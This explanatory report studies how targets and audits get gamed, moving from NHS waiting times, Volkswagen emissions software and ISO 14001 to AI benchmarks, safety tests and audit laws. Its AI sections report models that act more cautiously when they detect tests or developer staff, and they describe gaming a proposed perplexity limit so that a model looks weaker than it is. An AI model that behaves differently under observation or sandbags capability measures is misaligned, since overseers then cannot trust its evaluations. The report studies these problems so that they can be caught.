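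Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. By March 2003, almost nobody in England was recorded as having waited over a year for planned hospital treatment. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares who had waited that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

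*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares official figures with evidence from patients and inspectors. Official data for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients were seen within the four-hour limit, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they were. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

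Bevan and Hood accepted that some of the improvement might be real, but said nobody knew how much because the government did not systematically audit the data. The patient surveys suggest that some of it was real. The share of patients who reported being seen within four hours had risen from 69% two years earlier, though it stayed well below the official figure.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) later examined how the four-hour target affected patients. It used data on 24.7 million emergency visits from 2011 to 2013, when hospitals had to deal with 95% of patients within four hours. Far more patients left just before the four-hour mark than expected by chance. Gruber and colleagues used patients who left well before or well after that mark to estimate the smooth pattern that waiting times would have followed without the target. They then compared outcomes with what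 this pattern implied, adjusting for sicker patients' tendency to wait longer.

The NHS's four-hour waiting time target shortened affected patients' waits by 21 minutes and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14%. Their risk of dying within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%. In *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, the Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that this meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

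Doctors also gamed the target by admitting about 12% more of the affected patients to hospital wards, which ended their measured wait. These extra admissions led to no significant increase in procedures or time in hospital, so many were probably made only to meet the target. They also helped to raise costs by about 5%.

Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved lives, so Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients for whom only one of these changed much. For patients with severe diagnoses, the target cut waits more than it did for other patients but did not increase admissions more, and deaths fell further. When the wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions, yet deaths fell by about as much as at other times. The shorter waits therefore seem to have reduced deaths. Patients with sepsis or strokes, who need quick treatment, benefited most, while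 those with several kinds of cancer did not benefit.

The estimate depends on the assumption that patients whom staff hurried through would otherwise have resembled those who still waited more than four hours. The two groups matched in age and in how often they came by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, but this difference would probably make the estimated benefit too small. The study's data start in 2011, so they can't show how much of the reported improvement before 2005 was real.

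Results from New Zealand are similar. A study of 18 of the country's 20 health districts found that a national six-hour target was associated with hundreds fewer deaths, according to the Health Research Council of New Zealand, which helped fund the study.

### Hospitals during inspection week

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, inspects them without warning every 18 to 36 months. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena compared older patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. The difference was small and imprecise overall, but at major teaching hospitals the risk of death was nearly 6% lower for patients admitted during inspection weeks.

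Inspectors watch whether staff wash their hands and follow safety procedures, but fewer infections do not explain the drop in deaths during inspections. Infection rates did not change, and neither did most of the other safety measures, as Miller (2017) reports in *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway*. The benefit also disappeared soon after the inspectors left. Barnett and his colleagues suspected that staff had paid more attention while someone was watching.

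Saving lives during the week of an inspection is almost the reverse of means-ends inversion, which should improve the items on an inspector's list and leave patients no better off. But the result is hardly a success for accreditation, since whatever saved lives that week did not become routine. A hospital that judged its normal standard of care by what the inspectors saw would have overestimated it.

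Research on accreditation is mildly favourable overall. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported positive effects, five reported none, and no study concluded that accreditation did overall harm. Hospitals that comply closely with accreditation standards may also be better run in other ways, which would make accreditation look more effective than it is. The choice of accreditor seems to matter little. In *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026), hospitals under one American accreditor differed significantly from those under another on only one of 24 measures, about what chance would produce.

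### Environmental certificates

To be certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, a company must adopt an environmental policy, set its own objectives, train staff and check its progress. An auditor then certifies this management system. The standard doesn't limit how much a factory may pollute, so a certified factory can still pollute heavily.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared ISO 14001 certification with an independent measure, government records of whether factories broke air pollution law. They studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance. They tried to account for the possibility that cleaner companies were more likely to join, which is difficult to do with records alone.

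Olivier Boiral studied nine certified Canadian organizations in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007). He found that much of the activity was ceremonial, with documents that meant more to auditors than to employees, although the standard also brought some practical improvements. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann helped reconcile the two findings in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011). They found that certified facilities that implemented the standard thoroughly performed better environmentally than those that implemented it poorly. An average across all certified facilities therefore mixes companies that changed their work with companies that mainly acquired a certificate, and a customer who sees only the certificate can't tell which is which.

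### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

European regulators used to measure new cars' emissions only in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Manufacturers knew the sequence and could design for it. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, compared official carbon dioxide figures with drivers' fuel records. Real emissions were about 8% above the official figure for cars sold in 2001 and 39% above for those sold in 2017. Much of the increase in this gap came from legal use of loopholes in the test.

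The discrepancy was much worse for nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. In 2014 the ICCT reported that 15 modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the European limit on the road. That year engineers at West Virginia University published road tests of three diesel cars sold in America. Two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the American limit, though both models had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its software detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions properly only during it. It had installed such software in about 11 million cars.

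From September 2017 the European Union also required new models to pass a test on ordinary roads, with measuring equipment attached to the car. It at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, and later tightened this. A road test varies with traffic, weather and route, so it is harder to design a car just to pass it. Roadside measurements later found that diesel cars approved under the new rules emit far less nitrogen oxide than earlier models. The Volkswagen scandal and its legal costs probably also contributed to the drop.

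Carbon dioxide is a useful comparison because the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test for it but set no limit on emissions on the road. The ICCT found that the gap between laboratory and road emissions fell to about 8% for cars sold in 2018, then grew to 14% by 2022. The new test helped at first, but manufacturers could learn to do well on it too.

### When the outcome moved with the number

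In these studies, a target was more likely to improve the outcome when it was hard to meet without doing some of the work it was meant to encourage. The four-hour target improved outcomes because waiting is itself dangerous for some patients, so a doctor who hurried a stroke patient only to avoid a fine still got them treated sooner. An ISO 14001 certificate is less closely tied to its purpose, since a company can write a policy and hold meetings without reducing pollution.

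This effect is weaker when there are easier ways to reach the number. Mixed-grade classes in Chicago had less cheating because cheating took more effort there, and a road test makes it harder for a car that is clean only in a laboratory to pass. Sometimes a target improves one part of the work by taking resources from another. The eye clinic may really have seen its new patients sooner, but this left existing patients, whose appointments didn't count toward the target, worse off.

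An independent measure would have to cover both groups of patients to reveal this, and it would have to stay independent. If states rewarded schools for NAEP results, teachers would prepare pupils for NAEP, and it would no longer be a good check on the state tests. Bevan and Hood therefore proposed that overseers leave some details of how they would measure performance uncertain until afterwards.

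For many purposes no such measure exists. Researchers can write new questions to check an AI model's benchmark scores, much as Koretz did with the discarded maths test. But catastrophes are too rare to provide a similar check on a safety framework.

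## Measurement studies of tests for AI models

AI developers run two main kinds of test on a model. Capability tests, usually called benchmarks, measure what it can do, such as fixing bugs in software. Safety tests measure how it tends to behave, for example whether it lies or helps with dangerous requests. Developers advertise high scores on both. But some safety frameworks also use capability scores to judge how dangerous a model is, and a high score can oblige the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. A developer can therefore have reason to raise a model's score on a benchmark for customers and to lower it for the safety review.

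### Picking the best of many variants

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating, which is similar to a chess rating. Because visitors write their own questions, a developer can't train a model on them in advance.

Some companies could also raise their scores because Arena let them test unreleased models privately and publish only the results they liked (Singh et al., 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion*). Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025.

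Testing many variants raises the published score even if none of them is better, because every score includes some luck in who voted and what they asked. If the scores of 20 equally good variants follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 27 points (an assumed figure, unrelated to Meta's 27 variants), the gain is 1.87 × 27, or about 50 points. On Arena's scale, a model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of their contests.

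| Equally good variants tested | Average lead of the best score, in standard deviations | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 42 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 50 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 54 |

The gain is smaller if each variant receives many votes, since luck then matters less. Singh and colleagues also tried the method on the live site. Two identical copies of one model received different scores, and the researchers could widen the difference by submitting different variants. The experiment shows that selecting the best-scoring variant can raise a model's score, but it doesn't show how much Meta gained by doing so.

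Variants usually differ in quality, and picking the best one is ordinary engineering. If half of the variation in scores reflects real differences, about half of the 50-point lead would remain after a new round of votes. Rescoring the chosen model using only new votes would therefore remove the part due to luck, much as the Chicago retest did for suspicious classes. Singh and colleagues recommended banning the withdrawal of scores and limiting the number of private variants. A limit of three would cut the gain from luck in the example from 50 points to 23.

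New votes would not correct for a model built to please voters. Meta's high-ranking entry was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower when Arena tested it. This is good evidence that the score had become a target, because Meta got its high rank with a different model from the one it was offering. It is weaker evidence of means-ends inversion, since Meta presumably wanted publicity and a high rank provided it.

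### Two coding benchmarks that wore out

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from open-source software projects. A model receives the code and a description of a problem and writes a fix. Automated tests that the model can't see then check the fix. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

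One reason was that many of the automated tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description left out. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

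The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers. The projects are public, and developers train their models on public code. OpenAI had one of its models question three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them mentioned a later version of the software, which had introduced the option that the hidden tests required.

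These two faults made each other worse. As scores rose, a growing share of the unsolved tasks had unfair tests, and a model that had seen the answer had the best chance of passing them. Further gains in score would therefore have partly reflected exposure to the answers.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best model score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

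The second audit improved on the first by also looking for tests that were too lax. The first had examined only tasks that a model often failed, so it was likely to find unfair failures but not undeserved passes. In the second, human reviewers found lax tests to be the most common problem in 9.4% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes that the tests missed.

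OpenAI's reaction is almost the reverse of means-ends inversion, because the company gave up a benchmark it had created, and then one it had recommended, once it had evidence against them. Epoch AI, an outside research group, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. The leak of answers does not show that anyone was trying to raise a score, since a developer that trains on much of the public internet will pick up test answers without intending to.

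The errors still matter for safety, because OpenAI uses coding results in its safety framework. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, which might lead to unnecessary precautions. Unfair tests make it look less capable, so the company could miss a dangerous ability.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything that capability benchmarks do not. They combined dozens of models' scores on standard capability tests into one general score per model, then compared it with the same models' safety scores. Some popular tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge had a correlation of about 0.8 with general capability, where 1 would mean that the two ranked the models identically. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by building a more capable model. On other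 safety tests, more capable models scored worse, for example because they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

A safety test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A more capable model may actually repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits its users whatever the cause. The correlation matters more to someone judging whether a company's safety research is working, who must look for improvement beyond what greater capability alone would bring.

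Ren and colleagues tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). They first asked a model neutral questions to find out its usual answers. They then pressured it to state something else, for instance by telling it to protect a company's reputation, and checked whether it contradicted those answers. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A truthfulness score that combines the two could therefore keep rising even if honesty did not improve.

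Both papers showed how a company could sincerely believe its safety work was succeeding when its models' scores were rising for another reason. Neither showed that any developer chose a safety test because it was easy to improve on. The models they tested are now old, so the exact correlations have probably changed.

### Answers that depend on who is asking

Some models can tell a test from ordinary use, so good behaviour in a safety test may not carry over to ordinary use. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported an experiment on a related problem. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who appeared to be asking. When the person asking seemed to work at an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

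The differences were small on average, so the experiment doesn't show that safety tests are worthless. But a small average difference can still matter, because safety tests are often used to look for rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10 in 10,000 requests from ordinary users but only 5 in 10,000 from its developer's staff. Its average behaviour would barely differ between the two groups, yet a test run by the staff would underestimate the rate of harmful answers to ordinary users by half.

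Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognized the person asking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models, so evaluators have lost a useful warning.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect an emissions test, but an AI model could learn to detect safety tests without anyone at the company intending it. If a developer keeps training a model until it does well on safety tests, the training may make the model safer, or it may make the model behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. The developer can't tell which happened from the test scores alone.

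### The proposal to limit AI by perplexity

Most of these tests were already in use when researchers found their weaknesses. Researchers can examine perplexity, a measure debated in late 2026, before anyone attaches consequences to it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, his colleagues Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed perplexity as a shared measure.

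Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next. Over *N* words,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three words, its perplexity is 4, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss. Researchers usually measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text.

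Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But during that time companies used loss for their own research and had good reason to measure it accurately, whereas a limit based on loss would give them a reason to want the measured loss to be higher.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes them.

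- **It misses later training.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of capability and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
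- **It is easy to game.** A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable, at almost no cost.
- **It would push companies towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this stage carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its own training exercises contributed to recent incidents.

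Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest how a company might game a perplexity limit. They point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. If one word in 300 contains a Z, and a company trains its model to give those words a ten-trillionth of their proper probability, the average loss rises by about 0.1 and a perplexity of 8 becomes 8.8. The model would look weaker than it is to anyone who checked only the perplexity.

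Larsen and colleagues nonetheless support a limit on perplexity as one part of a wider scheme. They think such a limit is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a definite number. Wijen described the same trade-off in sustainability standards, where a precise rule is easier to enforce but may be aimed at the wrong thing.

Kaplan's point about later training is well supported, but Pachocki had already acknowledged the problem, according to Larsen and colleagues. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this problem using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve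 the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially since companies under such a limit would put more effort into later training.

The proposal also leaves most of the enforcement unspecified. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

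### What might keep a test useful

Secret test questions stop models from learning the answers, but they would not have stopped Meta from choosing among 27 variants, since visitors to Arena were always asking new questions. Secrecy also can't fix a test that measures the wrong abilities. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, funders, a regulator and 51 groups of customers, in which the companies learned which investments raised their scores. Hiding the test items and how much each ability counted brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but further from it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden weights favoured. Dave and colleagues present this result as a source of hypotheses because it depends on the rules they built into the simulation.

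Evaluators could also retire tests on a schedule. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it, and examined it more closely only after progress had slowed. A retirement date would have forced a review even if nobody suspected a problem. But SWE-bench Pro stopped being useful much sooner, so a fixed date could easily be too late. A better rule might be to retire a benchmark when the share of tasks known to be broken approaches the share that the best model still fails. Those shares were about 16% and 19% for SWE-bench Verified, which was nearly due for retirement, and about 30% and 20% for SWE-bench Pro, which was overdue. Evaluators would need to run the old and new tests side by side for a while to keep track of long-term trends.

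Kaplan would use other measures alongside loss, including a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. A company that worsened its perplexity by avoiding the letter Z would still do well on a test of overall capability, so the trick would be easier to notice. But extra measures help only if they have different weaknesses. Ten safety tests whose scores all rise with general capability provide little more information than one. If a company can decide afterwards which of 20 results to publish, it benefits from luck as it would by choosing among 20 variants, so it should have to name the measures before it sees the scores.

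Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Real conversations would provide an independent check on a safety test, much as patient surveys did for English hospital targets. If the test predicted 2 harmful answers in 1,000 and a sample of real conversations contained 10 in 1,000, evaluators would know that the test had underestimated the rate.

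Steinhardt objected that random sampling doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Rare problems are especially hard to catch this way, since a random sample of 10,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of including a failure that occurs once in a million. Before a model's release, there are also no public conversations to sample. A developer could sample its employees' conversations instead, but Transluce's results suggest that models are more cautious with those employees.

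## Studies of audit reports written under AI audit rules

A better test helps only if somebody has to run it properly. Lawmakers and standards bodies write audit rules to ensure this, and researchers have compared the wording of two such rules with the reports that companies and laboratories wrote under them. One is a New York City law on hiring software, and the other is an American standard for software that analyses DNA from crime scenes. Both kinds of software are much narrower than the most advanced AI models, but the rules had to specify what any AI audit rule must: who is covered, what counts as an adequate test, and who checks.

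### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that employers may not use an automated employment decision tool, such as software that scores job applications, without a bias audit and certain notices. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023.

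The auditor compares how applicants of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups fare. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how to calculate an impact ratio. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

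American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could comply by publishing that figure, though other discrimination laws would still apply. The hope was that applicants would avoid unfair tools and that employers would therefore want fair ones.

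The employer also decides whether the law applies. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two companies buy the same scoring software. One gives the score 40% of the weight and the interview 35%, so it needs an audit, while the other reverses those weights and doesn't need one. Applicants can't see the weights at either company. Gerchick and colleagues cite Groves and colleagues' study of the rule-making, which found that industry lobbying helped shape this definition.

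### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, about five months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

Wright and colleagues found no audit report for about 95% of the employers, but this doesn't show that those employers broke the law, because nobody knows how many employers used a tool that the law covers. The 18 reports would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used one, and 6% if 300 did. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing report or notice. An employer might have no such tool, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool was out of scope. It might still be looking for an auditor, or have done the audit and kept the results private. It might have sent its notices by email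 or post, which is legal, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds nothing and can't tell whether the employer has broken the law.

An employer with a bad result also has a reason to keep it private. The city can fine the employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, but publishing a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs far more. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools might really have been that fair, but employers with worse figures might also have withheld them.

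### What the published audits left out

Gerchick and colleagues studied the quality of the audits that employers published. They spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which covered 116 audits, from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so they searched careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so only people who had saved a copy could still see the earlier results.

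Gerchick and colleagues concluded that the audits were incomplete evaluations of bias, though employers and vendors often presented them as more than that. One problem was missing demographic data. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.9. It also advances 10 of 40 applicants who didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women, the true ratio would be 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. They found that accounting for missing data could often put a tool below that threshold.

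They also criticized auditors for combining data in ways that readers couldn't follow, for using "test data" in place of records from real hiring, and for relying on measures that didn't match how employers used the tools. The median score can be such a measure. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, and publishing that figure would be accurate and comply with the law. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

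### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144 in its first two years. Timko and Schmidt summarize the review in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written for DCI, a consultancy that sells bias audits. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

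This comparison was in effect a back-check on the regulator, which did badly. One company can have several problems, and nobody has confirmed the violations, so the 17 potential problems don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The sample was also limited to companies that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already listed as having published audits, so the comparison can't be used to judge employers that published none.

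The department had the means to do better. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the same review, notes that the department's staff hadn't used their enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the commissioner at the time had told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law.

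Mayuga also said the department, which relied mostly on complaints for enforcement, had received few. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation. So the low number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

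The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, and more thorough reviews with technical help. But Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to investigate all the potential violations, because it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The methods it had been using would probably have missed such non-compliance.

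The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, along with more money, more staff and a research division. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns clients to expect more aggressive enforcement and tells them to list their automated hiring tools. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a bill, in committee in May 2026, that would create an AI oversight office inside the department with its own complaints website. These changes should help, but extra staff could still miss the same problems. The Comptroller could check whether they do by repeating the comparison on a new set of published audits.

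### A DNA standard that older audits already met

In New York, the regulator might have caught many of the faults by applying the rules as written. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines a standard whose wording was the problem.

DNA from a crime scene is often a mixture from several people. Forensic laboratories use software to calculate a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the evidence fits two explanations, typically that the suspect contributed to the mixture and that an unknown person did. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that 91 American laboratories use it. A laboratory must test such software before using it on real cases. ASB 018, a standard that a forensic standards board published in 2020, sets out what the testing must include. The testing is meant to show which kinds of sample the software handles reliably,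 so that the laboratory doesn't use it on the others.

Some judges have excluded DNA results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another case, the judge counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting the evidence.

Jin and colleagues found five test reports in the only central public collection they knew of. They listed every action in ASB 018 that a laboratory "shall" take, gave each the most permissive reading, and looked for any passage in the reports that could satisfy it. By this test, all five reports could count as compliant. Jin and colleagues then worked out the standard's aims from its text and an official factsheet, and found that the reports fell short of those aims at every stage, from choosing what to test to documenting the results. For example, the Maryland State Police laboratory found that the software missed true contributors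 in up to 16% of comparisons and concluded that it had performed "as expected", without having stated what error rate it would accept. None of the laboratories used the errors they found to rule out any kind of sample.

Only the Maryland laboratory claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three of the reports are older than the standard. The study therefore shows what the wording allows, which may differ from what a strict assessor would accept. The sample is also small, with five reports out of probably about a hundred, and two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. Still, if a laboratory could pass with a report written before the standard existed, the standard gave it no reason to improve.

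### How "consider" and "address" let a laboratory comply

The software can't work without an analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. Analysts often get it wrong. In a 2021 test by New York City's laboratory, they underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then failed to identify some of the true contributors.

ASB 018 requires laboratories to "consider the effect of overestimating and underestimating the number of contributors". A laboratory can do this by entering the wrong number for a few samples and noting whether the likelihood ratio goes up or down. The standard also requires laboratories to "address" the software's accuracy and error rates. A laboratory can do that by testing the software with the correct number of contributors, which it knows because it mixed the samples itself. The Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories used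 the correct number in their main tests of error rates. A laboratory that does both complies with these requirements, but it won't know how often the software is wrong when an analyst has to estimate the number of contributors.

Some invented error rates show how much this could matter. Suppose the software misses 2% of true contributors when the estimate is correct and 20% when it is too low. If analysts underestimate as often as they did in New York's five-person samples, the overall rate is

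(15/40 × 2%) + (25/40 × 20%) ≈ 13%

The laboratory could report the 2%, add that low estimates tend to reduce the likelihood ratio, and satisfy both requirements.

The word "address" lets a laboratory do even less than this. The Palm Beach laboratory didn't measure the precision of the version it was testing, meaning how much the results vary when the software runs again on the same sample. It argued that its earlier tests of an older version and its other experiments were enough.

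### Which kind of failure each case is

These cases include several kinds of failure, which need different remedies. The table adds non-adoption, in which an organization never takes up the rule.

| What happened | Kind of failure | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An employer used a covered tool and published no audit | Non-adoption | Weak; Wright and colleagues could not tell these employers from those outside the law's scope |
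| A company published an audit that broke the law's requirements | Policy-practice decoupling | Moderate; the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems, but nobody has confirmed them |
| City staff had a workbook for reviewing audits and did not use it | Policy-practice decoupling | Strong; the Comptroller examined the department's procedures directly |
| An audit met the law's requirements but was a poor guide to bias | Means-ends decoupling | Strong for the faults in the audits; unknown for how many tools are biased |
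| A laboratory could satisfy ASB 018 without limiting its use of the software | Means-ends decoupling | Moderate; it depends on a permissive reading, and only one laboratory claimed to comply |

None of these is a clear case of means-ends inversion. Nobody has measured whether hiring became fairer under Local Law 144 or whether ASB 018 reduced errors in criminal cases, so there isn't even the weakest sign of inversion, which would be compliance rising while outcomes stay flat. It is also hard to tell from the documents what people believed, since an employer that publishes a flattering audit may only want to avoid a fine.

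The city's refusal to investigate all the potential violations comes closest to means-ends inversion, because the department knew that its reviews had missed them. But it cited a lack of resources and agreed to change how it does future reviews, whereas someone devoted to the procedure would have defended it. In the laboratories, a sign of inversion would be an analyst using software they knew was unreliable for a certain kind of sample because the testing had complied with ASB 018.

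### Writing requirements that are harder to satisfy on paper

Jin and colleagues advise people who write standards to work out the least that someone could do to meet each requirement. They would then have the standard specify who does the work, the minimum they must do, and any earlier steps that the requirement depends on. Applied to the number of contributors, their advice might produce something like this:

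1. Before testing, the laboratory states which kinds of sample it intends to analyse and the highest error rates it will accept.
2. The laboratory's own analysts estimate the number of contributors in every test sample.
3. The laboratory reports the error rates that result from those estimates, separately for each kind of sample.
4. It does not use the software on any kind of sample that exceeded its limits.

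The second step matters because the software's developer seems to have done some of the testing itself. In Colorado, the laboratory's quality director wrote that the developer had submitted the summary and data files. Jin and colleagues also want people outside the laboratories, particularly defence lawyers, to help write the standard, since laboratories will prefer wording that lets them carry on as before. For hiring audits, Gerchick and colleagues suggest a public archive and a standard format, which would let outsiders compare results from year to year.

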